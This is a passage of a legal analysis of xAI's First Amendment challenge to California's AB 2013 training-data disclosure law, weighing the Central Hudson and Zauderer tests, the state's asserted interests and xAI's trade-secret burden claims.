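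A decision on the climate laws could bind the panel in xAI's case if it came first. Even if California lost that appeal, it could still have a good argument here. An emissions report describes a whole company, including parts of its business that a given customer never deals with, and a risk report mainly interests investors. A training-data summary describes one product for people deciding whether to use it.

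## Which test applies if the summaries are commercial speech?

If the summaries are commercial speech, strict scrutiny does not apply, and the court has to choose between *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*, which could decide the speech claim. Judge Bernal applied *Central Hudson* and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning under it. But in the same passage, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the law met the *Zauderer* standard.

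Courts disagree about when to apply the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three views. Some judges use *Central Hudson* for laws that restrict commercial speech and *Zauderer* for laws that compel it. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, so a compelled disclosure that does not meet *Zauderer*'s conditions can still survive under *Central Hudson*. A minority would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that prevent advertising from deceiving people. xAI takes the minority view and also argues that *Central Hudson* does not cover compelled speech, which would leave only strict scrutiny.

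### The missing court costs

In 1982 the lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers, offering to represent women injured by a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield in return for a share of any money recovered. The advertisement said that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it didn't say they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for that omission, for including a drawing of the device, and for encouraging readers to sue. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could discipline him for the omission, but not for the drawing or the encouragement.

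Lawyers distinguish between "fees", which they charge for their own work, and "costs", such as the price of filing a case. The justices thought many readers would not know the difference and would expect to owe nothing if they lost. They found the risk so obvious that Ohio did not need a survey to prove it.

In its Supreme Court brief, xAI sets out the Court's two reasons for reviewing the requirement leniently. First, an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate facts, because the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly for its value to consumers. Second, a state may ban misleading advertisements altogether, so it may take the milder step of requiring an extra sentence.

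Much of the dispute depends on which of these reasons matters more. The usefulness of accurate information is a reason to be lenient with almost any factual disclosure about a product, but the power to ban misleading advertisements justifies leniency only when there is a misleading advertisement to ban.

### Only for misleading advertisements?

xAI says that the Supreme Court has never applied *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising. It relies most on *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010). Congress had ordered businesses that help people with their debts, including law firms, to say in their advertisements that the help might involve filing for bankruptcy. A Minnesota law firm objected. The Court applied *Zauderer* and upheld the requirement, which it described as a response to "inherently misleading commercial advertisements" that promised debt relief without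 mentioning bankruptcy.

*Milavetz* fits xAI's description, but the Court also used the lenient test because Congress had required a disclosure without limiting what the firms could say. The Court did not have to decide which test applies when a law requires a disclosure and nobody has misled anyone.

xAI also cites *United Foods*, the mushroom case, where the Court refused to use *Zauderer* to save the compelled payments because they were not "necessary to make voluntary advertisements nonmisleading for consumers". Those words support xAI. But the grower had to pay for a message it disagreed with, namely that mushrooms are worth buying whoever grows them. The case did not involve a company stating facts about its own product.

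xAI's third authority is *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission had made companies investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies then had to report, to the commission and on their own websites, that they had not found certain products to be "conflict free". The court held that this violated the First Amendment. xAI quotes its observation that the Supreme Court had limited *Zauderer* "emphatically and, one may infer, intentionally", and says that the limit was to correcting misleading advertising.

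The D.C. Circuit wrote "advertising", not "misleading advertising". The narrower wording would have conflicted with *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), in which the full court had refused a year earlier to limit *Zauderer* to correcting deception. Meat companies had challenged a rule requiring labels to state where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The government did not defend the rule as a way to correct deception. The majority applied *Zauderer* anyway, reasoning that a seller's interest in withholding accurate facts is just as small when it has deceived nobody.

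The Ninth Circuit has also said twice that *Zauderer* applies even when a law is not meant to prevent deception. It "squarely" addressed the question and held that it does in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), about the city's cell phone notice. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes the passage at length in its brief supporting California. An enlarged panel of eleven judges repeated the point in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), about the city's required health warning on ads for sugary drinks. The three judges in xAI's case cannot overrule either decision, so xAI can realistically win its argument that *Zauderer* is limited to preventing deception only in the Supreme Court or before another enlarged panel.

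The Supreme Court's position is less certain. Legal Advocates points to *Moody*, the social media case, in which the Court cited *Zauderer* when it told lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures "unduly burden expression", even though those disclosures had nothing to do with misleading advertisements. This support is modest because the lower courts had already used *Zauderer* and the justices were not deciding whether they should have. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the Court recently declined to reconsider the test's scope in a case about graphic warnings on cigarettes. The Court's refusal to hear that case does not mean it agreed with the lower court's ruling.

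A sentence in *NIFLA*, the case about pregnancy centers, is better evidence for California. In a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, xAI cites *NIFLA* in accepting that *Zauderer* may also cover "health and safety warnings" because of their long history. The justices said there that they were not questioning such warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products." xAI left out the second category, which sounds like AB 2013. The sentence did not decide anything in *NIFLA*, but it is difficult to reconcile with a rule that limits *Zauderer* to deception.

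### Companies that are not advertising

California has a harder case for applying *Zauderer* when the company is not advertising. The law's supporters can point to meat labels, cell phone notices and soda warnings, but all of those reach customers on a package, in a shop or in an advertisement, whereas the summaries are posted on a developer's website.

The manufacturers' case helps xAI more on this point than on deception. The D.C. Circuit declined to apply *Zauderer* to disclosures unconnected to advertising or point-of-sale labels, and the companies had to post their reports on their own websites, as AI developers must. The decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, and its subject was much more charged than training data, since the required phrase implied that a company shared some moral responsibility for a war. Still, its facts are the closest of any decision xAI cites on *Zauderer*.

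Other courts have applied *Zauderer* beyond advertising. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, the Fifth Circuit used it for explanations of share buybacks that companies had to give in securities filings. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also applied it to state laws that made social media platforms publish their moderation policies, which are fairly similar to a summary of training data. The Supreme Court set aside both social media rulings in *Moody* for unrelated reasons, so they no longer count as precedent, but the Ninth Circuit judges in *X Corp.* expressly said that they were not disagreeing with them.

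Legal Advocates also cites *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA*, a 2003 Ninth Circuit case that it classes as a *Zauderer* decision. The court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency rule requiring operators of storm sewers, mostly towns and cities, to tell the public how to dispose of toxic substances safely. If that classification is right, the Ninth Circuit has applied the *Zauderer* test to speakers who were not selling anything. But the comparison is loose, because a city that gives disposal advice is very different from a company with commercial secrets.

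*CTIA* is probably California's best precedent here too. Berkeley required any shop that sold or leased phones to give customers the notice, even if the shop had never advertised. xAI likewise offers Grok to the public, and because people use it online, a page on the developer's website is about the closest equivalent to a label on the box. The argument would be stronger if AB 2013 required developers to put the summary where users would see it, but they can post it anywhere on their site, and some users will never come across it.

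*CTIA* does not directly cover AB 2013, but the panel could reasonably extend it. The panel could also follow *Stolfi*, where the court upheld Oregon's price-reporting requirement under *Central Hudson*. xAI says the judges "did not dispute" that *Zauderer* was inapplicable. That is well short of a holding, and a court that upholds a law under the harder test need not consider an easier one.

### Factual and uncontroversial

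For decades, until *NIFLA*, few cases depended on whether a disclosure was "uncontroversial", as *Zauderer* requires. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the main notice, partly because the notice concerned services that the state provided and the pregnancy centers did not, and partly because those services included abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Businesses have since argued that a disclosure is controversial whenever its subject is. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *CTIA*. The judges accepted that people disagree about radiation from phones, but said a true statement does not become controversial merely because it is connected to a disputed subject. The pregnancy centers had to promote what they existed to oppose, whereas Berkeley did not make phone shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". The judges took "factual" to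 mean literally true, but excluded literally true statements that are misleading.

Later panels have also found controversy in scientific disputes. The two main cases concerned Proposition 65, the California law that requires warnings about chemicals that may cause cancer. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits to enforce the warning for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in foods such as French fries, bread and coffee when they are fried, baked or roasted. The standard warning said that the chemical was "known to the State of California to cause cancer", but the state relied largely on experiments with laboratory animals, and scientists disagreed about whether the amounts in food harm people.

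*National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. A World Health Organization agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California offered milder versions of its cancer warning, but the court found them all controversial because of "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources".

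AB 2013 looks legally safer than either warning. It does not make a developer say that its model is dangerous or endorse a conclusion that experts dispute. Legal Advocates argues that xAI's answers must be true unless the company reports them inaccurately. This doesn't fully account for the exception for statements that are true but misleading. A reader might assume, for example, that a model trained on more data is better. But the developer writes its own summary and can add an explanation, whereas the state wrote the cancer warnings.

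Of the twelve items, the one on copyright is the most likely to embarrass a developer, because artists, authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training on their work. Whether that training was lawful is controversial, but the developer has to disclose only whether its datasets contain copyrighted material. That is a factual question, and for a model trained on the public internet the answer is widely known to be yes. Under the approach in *CTIA*, the disclosure should therefore count as factual and uncontroversial.

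xAI's complaint tried a different comparison with *NIFLA*. As Sokhansanj describes it, the company suggested that legislators' concern about bias in AI made the disclosures politically controversial. He replies that the law does not require developers to report on bias or on what they do about it.

A disclosure law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge when it requires a company's judgment than when it asks only what a product contains. Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products pose to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked that requirement because businesses would have had to "opine" on which content was harmful. AB 2013's two questions about purpose carry a similar risk only if the attorney general demands a developer's views on contested content.

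The panel may not have to decide whether the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. According to Legal Advocates, xAI has dropped its objection that they are not, and appeals courts usually ignore arguments that the appellant leaves out of its opening brief. Legal Advocates says xAI dropped it for the "obvious reason" that the objection fails. That may be right, but xAI also had less reason to spend its limited pages on the conditions of the *Zauderer* test because it argues that the test does not apply at all.

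### Does *Central Hudson* cover compelled speech?

In its Supreme Court brief, xAI calls it a "category error" to use *Central Hudson* for a law that compels speech, arguing that the Court has used that relaxed test only for restrictions on speech. It cites a footnote in *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), in which the justices faulted a lower court for not explaining why a test for restrictions should govern compelled payments for advertising. It also cites a 2003 Sixth Circuit decision about fees that pork producers had to pay for pork advertising. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside on other grounds.

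Like *United Foods*, these cases are about making a business pay for advertising, not requiring it to disclose facts about its own product. xAI's rule would also usually apply stricter scrutiny to a requirement to state a product's contents than to a ban like the one in *Coors*. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's argument that bans and requirements deserve equal treatment.

The Ninth Circuit has already applied *Central Hudson* to compelled speech, in *Stolfi* for the drug-price reports and in *Wheat Growers* for the glyphosate warning, after deciding that *Zauderer* did not apply. xAI's argument is therefore mainly for the Supreme Court, where the company first spelled it out in support of the drug manufacturers.

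Legal Advocates starts from nearly the same premise as xAI, that *Central Hudson* is mainly for restrictions on speech, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It infers that courts should apply *Zauderer* to factual disclosures and *Central Hudson* to disclosures that do not qualify. This fits the Ninth Circuit's cases better than xAI's argument does, since the judges in *Wheat Growers* took those same steps.

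### Judge Bernal's choice

In explaining why he chose *Central Hudson*, Bernal wrote that "Plaintiff", meaning xAI, wanted him to apply *Zauderer*. "Plaintiff" is probably a slip for "Defendant". xAI cited neither case in its injunction motion, where it asked for strict scrutiny and said that the law would fail any heightened test. Sokhansanj reports that xAI sought to narrow *Zauderer* in its complaint.

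The judge's main reason was that the Supreme Court has made only "limited use" of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He noted that the Court in *Milavetz* had mentioned an earlier case in which it applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not likely to mislead. He wrote that AB 2013 was "even further afield" from the setting in which *Zauderer* arose.

This reasoning is not very convincing. The earlier case, *In re R.M.J.* (1982), concerned Missouri's restrictions on what a lawyer could put in his advertisements. Everyone agrees that *Central Hudson* applies to restrictions, so the case is little help in deciding which test applies to disclosures. And even if the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* sparingly, a federal trial judge in California has to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions in *CTIA* and *American Beverage*, which held that *Zauderer* is not limited to disclosures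 that prevent deception.

*Stolfi* gave Bernal a better reason to apply *Central Hudson*. It was the circuit's most recent decision on a law of this kind, the panel had applied *Central Hudson*, and Bernal had already followed the decision on whether the summaries were commercial speech. The disclosures AB 2013 requires are also far removed from any advertisement or point of sale, which gives a careful judge some reason to hesitate, whatever the law is on deception.

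The trial judge's choice of test does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which decides questions of law for itself and can uphold a ruling for reasons the judge did not give. California can therefore defend its victory under *Zauderer*. In its brief, as quoted by MLex, the state says AB 2013 requires "important factual information", and Popular AI reports that the state wants a less demanding test than xAI does. Legal Advocates explicitly asks for *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute argues that xAI loses under a relaxed standard because the law informs users about AI systems and does not appear to burden the company's speech unduly.

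The judges could also leave the disagreement unresolved. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that some courts start with *Central Hudson* and, if the law satisfies that test, never reach *Zauderer*. Doing the same here would be an easy way to uphold Bernal's order, but developers and legislators still wouldn't know which test governs the next disclosure law.

### How the choice changes xAI's case

The choice of test matters most for how closely the law must fit California's aim, which several of xAI's arguments concern. The company says consumers would learn more from its "model cards", documents about how its models perform, or from outside testing. It also objects to writing summaries for models that few people still use.

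These points are serious under *Central Hudson*. A court could accept that people benefit from knowing what went into the current version of Grok and still ask why California needs the same document for Grok-1. Bernal expected such questions to arise later in the case. He said evidence might show that the summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law is "more extensive than necessary".

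Under *Zauderer* the same points are much weaker. A state does not have to choose the most useful disclosure or exempt every product that is no longer popular. xAI could still argue that the law is unduly burdensome, but Legal Advocates cites *Milavetz* and *NIFLA* to argue that the relevant burden is a chilling effect on protected speech. A summary on a separate web page leaves xAI free to say whatever it likes about Grok elsewhere. If Legal Advocates is right, the cost of preparing the summary would matter little, and xAI would have to explain why giving information to competitors makes it speak less freely.

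Sokhansanj and Arnold say that most disclosure laws survive once a court applies *Zauderer*. San Francisco's soda warning was an exception. The city required the warning to fill at least a fifth of each advertisement, and an enlarged Ninth Circuit panel blocked it because the city had not shown that the warning needed so much space.

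## Is informing consumers a good enough reason to compel disclosure?

Both commercial-speech tests require a substantial government interest. California says it wants to help people choose among AI products. xAI replies that this is only "consumer curiosity", which courts do not accept as a reason to compel speech. It argues that if the Ninth Circuit accepts that reason here, no disclosure law will ever fail.

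### What California wanted

AB 2013 has no statement of purpose, so the best evidence of its aims is in legislative staff's analyses. Consumer choice comes up most often. Assemblymember Irwin said that people could use the documentation to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quotes her as also expecting people to use it to decide whether they trusted a system and to take precautions against its shortcomings.

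Legislators had other concerns. In April 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee complained that major developers, rushing to collect data, had scraped websites containing images of child sexual abuse and introduced biases into their systems. Senate analyses from June and August said transparency would help with biases and with "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce as if they were fact. They also mentioned privacy and copyright.

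California may have given fewer reasons for the law in the trial court than it does on appeal. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says consumer curiosity was the only interest the state asserted there. "Curiosity" is xAI's word, and Judge Bernal described the goal as "transparency for consumers". The state's appeal brief, as quoted by MLex, says the information will help people choose a model "relative to other options on the market". The state also says the information will help trace a system's biases and limitations. Both reasons appear in the 2024 analyses, so California did not invent them for the appeal.

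California's allies have added justifications that look newer. Legal Advocates argues that the summaries serve public health, for instance by showing whether a developer used data linked to suicidal thoughts or "AI psychosis", a name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen in conversations with chatbots. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so.

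These may be good reasons to want the summaries, but neither appears in the legislative passages that the briefs quote. That could matter under *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court said in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) that the test does not let judges replace the interests a state has put forward with their own. California can more safely rely on privacy, copyright, bias and child safety, because legislators raised them before voting.

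### Where the curiosity rule comes from

The rule comes from *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sided with dairy producers and held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify forcing a company to make even an accurate statement. Vermont had required sellers to identify dairy products from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Many shoppers wanted this information, but the federal Food and Drug Administration had found no significant difference in the milk. Vermont did not claim that the hormone endangered anyone's health and relied instead on the public's right to know.

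Five years later the same court upheld another Vermont law, which required labels on products containing mercury. The court said *Amestoy* applied only when a state had no interest beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity, and here Vermont wanted to keep mercury out of the environment.

xAI traces the rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Riley*, the fundraisers' case, which it says "dictated" it. That is a stretch. The justices did say that North Carolina's interest in telling donors how charities spend their money was less weighty than the state claimed. But they were applying a much stricter test, because they regarded appeals for charity as fully protected speech, and they were not discussing people who buy a product.

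Companies now raise the curiosity objection routinely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made it against California's social media law in *X Corp.*

### How *Stolfi* distinguished curiosity from an information gap

Judge Lucy Koh wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Stolfi* (2025), and Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. The panel accepted that consumer curiosity is not enough to justify compelled disclosure. But it found that Oregon had a different interest, in reducing the "asymmetries" between drug manufacturers and their customers, who know much less. The panel thought that narrowing this gap would help buyers make informed purchases, make the market more efficient, and give drug purchasers some leverage in negotiations with manufacturers.

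On this view, reducing an information asymmetry differs from satisfying curiosity because the state is trying to change what happens in a market, not just give people information they would like to have.

The *Stolfi* panel also required little evidence. As xAI describes the opinion, Oregon had no "empirical evidence" that price-transparency laws lower drug prices, and the judges relied on common sense instead. The Supreme Court demanded more in *Edenfield*, in which Florida had banned accountants from soliciting clients in person. Florida had to show that the harms it feared were real and that its ban would materially reduce them. It had no studies or anecdotes, and it lost. But *Stolfi* is not an outlier, because the Court acknowledged in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) that a state may sometimes rely on history, consensus and "simple common sense".

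Only part of this reasoning applies to AI. A purchaser that knows how a manufacturer arrived at a price can use that knowledge to bargain. Someone who subscribes to Grok does not bargain with xAI, although a bank or a government department might. California's case therefore depends mostly on the idea that the summaries will help people make informed choices.

### Is the distinction circular?

xAI says that there is no difference between satisfying curiosity and reducing an information gap. Suppose a state announces that consumers would benefit from a certain fact. Under *Stolfi*, xAI argues, this belief gives the state a substantial interest in transparency. The court must then ask whether compelled disclosure advances that interest, and of course it does, because the most direct way to make something transparent is to force it into the open. "That is no test at all," xAI told the Supreme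 Court.

Its examples are meant to show how far this could go:

- A state could ask Rolex why it charges what it does for a watch.
- Whole Foods could have to reveal whether it really buys its groceries from sustainable sources.
- Apple could have to report whether its suppliers obey labor laws.
- A clothing brand could have to publish what it spends on electricity.

Some shoppers would change their purchases if they knew these things, and each company knows far more about them than its customers do.

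xAI's best-known authority is Brett Kavanaugh, who was an appeals judge in 2014 when the D.C. Circuit decided *American Meat Institute*, the case about country-of-origin labels on meat. Kavanaugh wrote that the government could not justify a disclosure rule simply by citing an interest in giving consumers information, since that would be true of every such rule. This "circular formulation", he warned, would drain *Central Hudson* of any meaning for compelled disclosures. He also quoted the Second Circuit's warning in *Amestoy* that there would be "no end to the information" states could require.

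xAI leaves out that Kavanaugh voted to uphold the labels. He thought that the government had a better reason than consumers' wishes, namely its long-standing interest in supporting American farmers and manufacturers. He also wrote only for himself, so xAI is wrong to cite his opinion as proof that "other circuits" have rejected the reasoning in *Stolfi*. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on three things together: the long history of origin labels, evidence that consumers wanted them on food, and their usefulness in an outbreak of food-borne illness. Consumer demand counted, although it was not enough by itself.

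Kavanaugh's approach could still be a problem for California if the case reaches the Supreme Court, where he now sits. Training-data summaries are new, unlike origin labels, which have existed for more than a century. The state would have a stronger argument before him if it relied on a traditional interest, such as safety or preventing fraud, rather than on transparency.

The circularity objection is partly right. If a state's interest is only that buyers have a piece of information, then making the seller provide it will always advance that interest, so any such law would meet that *Central Hudson* requirement. A court can still strike down a law that reaches further than necessary, and *X Corp.* protects companies from having to state opinions on political controversies. But neither limit justifies treating Apple's labor practices differently from Grok's training data.

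### The replies

California argues, in the part of its brief that MLex quotes, that the summaries help people make a decision. Legal Advocates makes the same argument at greater length, saying that buyers' concerns are "far from hypothetical" and not "idle curiosities". It argues that the gap between buyers and sellers is unusually wide in AI. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and adds that a few companies dominate the market because training a leading model costs so much. Another Stanford project, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, found that developers are least open about what goes into a model, including its data and computing power.

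Stephany Kim, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, said that the companies that build AI systems should not also control what the public learns about them. In its summary of the brief, the Institute argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The reference to citizens is risky for California because the more the training-data summaries matter to people as citizens, the less they resemble ordinary commercial speech.

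None of this fully answers xAI's question about limits. Smartphones also spread quickly, and a few companies make most of them, but that wouldn't entitle a state to make those companies disclose every fact about themselves.

xAI's own injunction motion suggests a better answer. There the company wrote that its models are only as good as their training, which is "only as good as the data the company utilizes." If so, information about the data is information about the quality of the product. That separates AB 2013 from the milk case, in which Vermont could not point to any difference between the two kinds of milk. It also separates it from several of xAI's examples, since a clothing brand's electricity bill has no bearing on how long a shirt will last.

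A court could therefore require a state to show that the hidden information affects how well a product works or what risks it poses to buyers. Under that test, California would have a good argument for making developers disclose whether a medical chatbot was trained on medical data, and a weaker one for making them disclose when they first used a dataset.

### Do people use this information?

The briefs offer less evidence that people will use the summaries than their number of citations suggests. Legal Advocates doesn't cite a survey or experiment in which people read an AB 2013 summary and chose a different model. Most of its sources show that training data can cause problems or that certain buyers have reason to care about it.

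In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers offer only an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and bad cars fill the market. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, an experiment published in April 2026, Alexander Erlei and colleagues studied how gaps in what people know about AI systems' capabilities affect such a market and people's willingness to use AI. They warn that complex systems can look accurate while "making costly errors or embedding hidden defects".

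The experiment supports California's claim that an information gap exists, but it is much weaker support for AB 2013's way of closing it. Legal Advocates cites the experiment only to describe the problem, and gives no result showing that people who read about training data become better at avoiding bad systems. xAI could even use the experiment to support its own case, since a gap in what buyers know about capabilities seems to call for better information about performance.

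Professional buyers have a more obvious use for the summaries. Legal Advocates cites a March 2026 warning from the law firm Proskauer that investment advisers might breach federal law if they use an AI tool without knowing whether it has taken in confidential information that could move a company's share price. Hospitals must protect patients' records, and employers already face lawsuits over AI hiring tools. Such customers have lawyers and engineers who can understand a description of data, so xAI's objection that the average consumer can't understand one does not apply to them. But a big customer can also demand the information in a contract, which is harder for a small business or an individual.

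Legal Advocates notes that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to cover some customers' liability if their AI products infringe copyright. Companies would be unlikely to make such promises if customers did not care about infringement. But a customer with that protection has less reason to study the training data, and nearly every developer of a general chatbot will give the same answer about whether its data includes copyrighted works. The question about licenses should be more useful to someone who wants to avoid models trained on unlicensed work.

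Privacy is similar. Models sometimes reproduce private text from their training data, such as an email address or a phone number. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its datasets include personal information, but for a model trained on the open internet the answer will usually be yes, and the reader does not learn whose information it is. A description of how the developer cleaned the data could help more, if the developer says it removed names and addresses.

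Legal Advocates gives two examples of bias. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will make poor predictions for weekends, and a model trained on scans of older patients may miss disease in younger ones. The examples show that bias can be a technical fault and not a political one, but they are less helpful as a defense of AB 2013, which covers only generative AI. A program that predicts traffic or classifies scans would probably not be covered. The concern does apply to chatbots that people consult about their health, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't require developers to report on bias. A reader would have to infer it from a general description of the data.

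Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, which Legal Advocates describes as an increase of 26,362% from 2024. The percentage is so large because the 2024 count was only about 13. The increase is still alarming, but it does not show how many of the videos came from models trained on abuse images.

A 2023 report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory is more relevant. It found such images in several well-known training datasets. A parent or a journalist can check a developer's datasets against Thiel's findings if the developer names them, but not if it says only that it used images from the public internet. So the value of a summary for this purpose depends almost entirely on how specific it is.

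### Does a high-level summary do enough?

How much detail the law requires is a problem for California throughout the *Central Hudson* analysis. The state's allies call the law modest because developers may answer in general terms, but more general answers do less to advance the state's interest. If California demands more detail, it strengthens xAI's complaint that the law reaches too far.

xAI, for its part, attacks a more demanding law than the one California passed. Its motion argued that "an exhaustive list of the raw datasets" would tell the average consumer nothing meaningful. AB 2013 requires a summary. The company also claimed that only its competitors have the expertise to benefit. But if rival engineers can learn something from a summary, so can independent researchers and product reviewers. Few people who buy a car could run a crash test, but many look at the ratings. CAIDP says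 that reporters and researchers already rely on transparency reports to assess AI risks, and consumers can benefit from their work without reading any summary themselves.

xAI would prefer to disclose how its models perform instead. In its model cards, xAI reports, for example, whether a model shows political bias and how it responds when asked for a wrong answer. (xAI says it publishes this to earn consumers' trust, which makes it harder to dismiss other people's interest in bias as political.) For many users, such tests are probably more helpful than a list of data sources, because they test the product directly and a model with excellent data can still perform badly.

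But performance tests can mislead people who know nothing about the training data. A group of AI researchers supporting California made this point, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They warned that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. The model may then score well because it has already seen the answers. This is a good reply to xAI in principle, although a developer could easily write a high-level summary that mentions no test questions. Model cards are also voluntary, so a company can decide what to include or stop publishing them.

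### Exemptions and narrower alternatives

Exemptions can defeat a law under *Central Hudson* if they make no sense given its purpose. In *Coors*, the government said that its ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels would stop brewers from competing to sell stronger beer. The Supreme Court was unconvinced, partly because federal law let brewers advertise their beer's strength in much of the country and required many wine labels to show alcohol content.

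AB 2013's exemptions are easier to defend because they fit a law about consumer choice fairly well. Ordinary consumers do not shop for aircraft autopilots or for military systems available only to federal agencies. They do buy security software, but describing its training data might help attackers.

The law fits some of the broader interests less well. Legal Advocates stresses bias in medicine, yet a tool that a hospital builds only for its own doctors needs no summary. Doctors need to know at least as much as patients do whether a system was trained on data from people like the patient. This gap doesn't seem large enough to invalidate the law, since a state can address part of a problem first, but it is another reason for California to rely mainly on consumer choice.

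The law's reach back to January 2022 is harder to justify. California could have limited the law to models that developers still offer, or to those with a significant number of users. Either version would help people choose a product almost as well. *Central Hudson* requires only a reasonable fit, as the Supreme Court said in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989). But a summary of a model that nobody can choose doesn't help consumers choose, so California would need another reason for requiring it, such as research into older systems.

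xAI also cites *X Corp.*, where the Ninth Circuit found California's social media reports more extensive than necessary to help consumers make informed decisions. That court was applying strict scrutiny, so the state had much less room for error.

In other compelled-speech cases, the Supreme Court has suggested that the state could spread the message itself. For example, California could have advertised its free and low-cost abortion services instead of making pregnancy centers do it. It can't describe xAI's datasets itself, because it doesn't know what is in them. *Riley* offers a closer alternative, since the justices said North Carolina could publish the financial forms it required fundraisers to file. California could likewise have collected the summaries and posted them on a state website, much as Oregon did with drug prices. That might spare xAI from speaking directly to the public,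 but the public would get the same information.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

Bernal treated nearly all of this as a question to be decided on the evidence. In the part of his order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he called xAI's allegation that the information had no clear value to consumers "not especially compelling". He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could usefully evaluate xAI's models by reading about the datasets behind them.

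He thought xAI might still win with evidence that the summaries were of limited use or that the law reached too far. He also repeated the rule that consumer curiosity is generally not enough to justify compelled disclosure, but added that the state might turn out to want more than "transparency for its own sake". Because so much was unsettled, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail but not a likelihood.

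The ruling is weakest in its treatment of the state's interest. Some consumer could surely use the summaries, but the same is true of almost any disclosure, which is xAI's complaint about circularity. Bernal did not say in this passage what interest California had beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity. He could have pointed to the legislature's concerns about privacy or child safety, or relied more directly on *Stolfi*'s reasoning about information gaps.

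xAI attacked this gap in its opening brief. By MLex's account, it said that Bernal had denied the injunction on "speculation" that California might someday find a reason that satisfies the test. The criticism is fair as far as his sentence about undiscovered interests goes. It is unfair to the rest of the passage, because the other evidence he expected, about limited usefulness and excessive breadth, would help xAI. The Ninth Circuit can also fill the gap itself, since the 2024 analyses are public and California does not need a trial to establish what its legislators said.

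## What would disclosure cost xAI?

In its complaint, xAI called the burden of AB 2013 "onerous and economically devastating", according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. If the burden is that heavy, it could decide the speech claim. A disclosure requirement fails *Zauderer* if it is unduly burdensome. It fails *Central Hudson* if it requires more disclosure than reasonably necessary, which is easier to show when the extra detail costs the company a lot and gives consumers little information.

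xAI's main fear is that a more detailed summary of its training data than the one it has posted would give away trade secrets. Paperwork is a smaller part of the cost. xAI told the trial court that it would have to find and catalog information about the data behind every model it has released, and that this work costs more for older models. But it posted a summary covering eight models the day after it sued.

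Legal Advocates maintains that only a chilling effect on speech counts as a burden under *Zauderer*. But it also relies on a Fifth Circuit decision about cigarette warnings, in which the court asked whether the burden was "excessive or disproportionate to the benefits gained". A court that weighs burdens against benefits could count commercial losses too. Legal Advocates also argues that a company recently valued at $250 billion will survive publishing a summary, which proves little, since a rich company can still lose something valuable. Its stronger argument is that xAI has never said what its burden is.

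### The secrets xAI claims

Under California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI claims that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. In its February reply brief, quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026), xAI also mentions "the unique make-up of its datasets".

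xAI has good evidence that it tries to keep this information secret. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and it stores datasets in places known only to people who need them. Access depends on an employee's role and ends when a project no longer requires it. The company also runs simulated security breaches.

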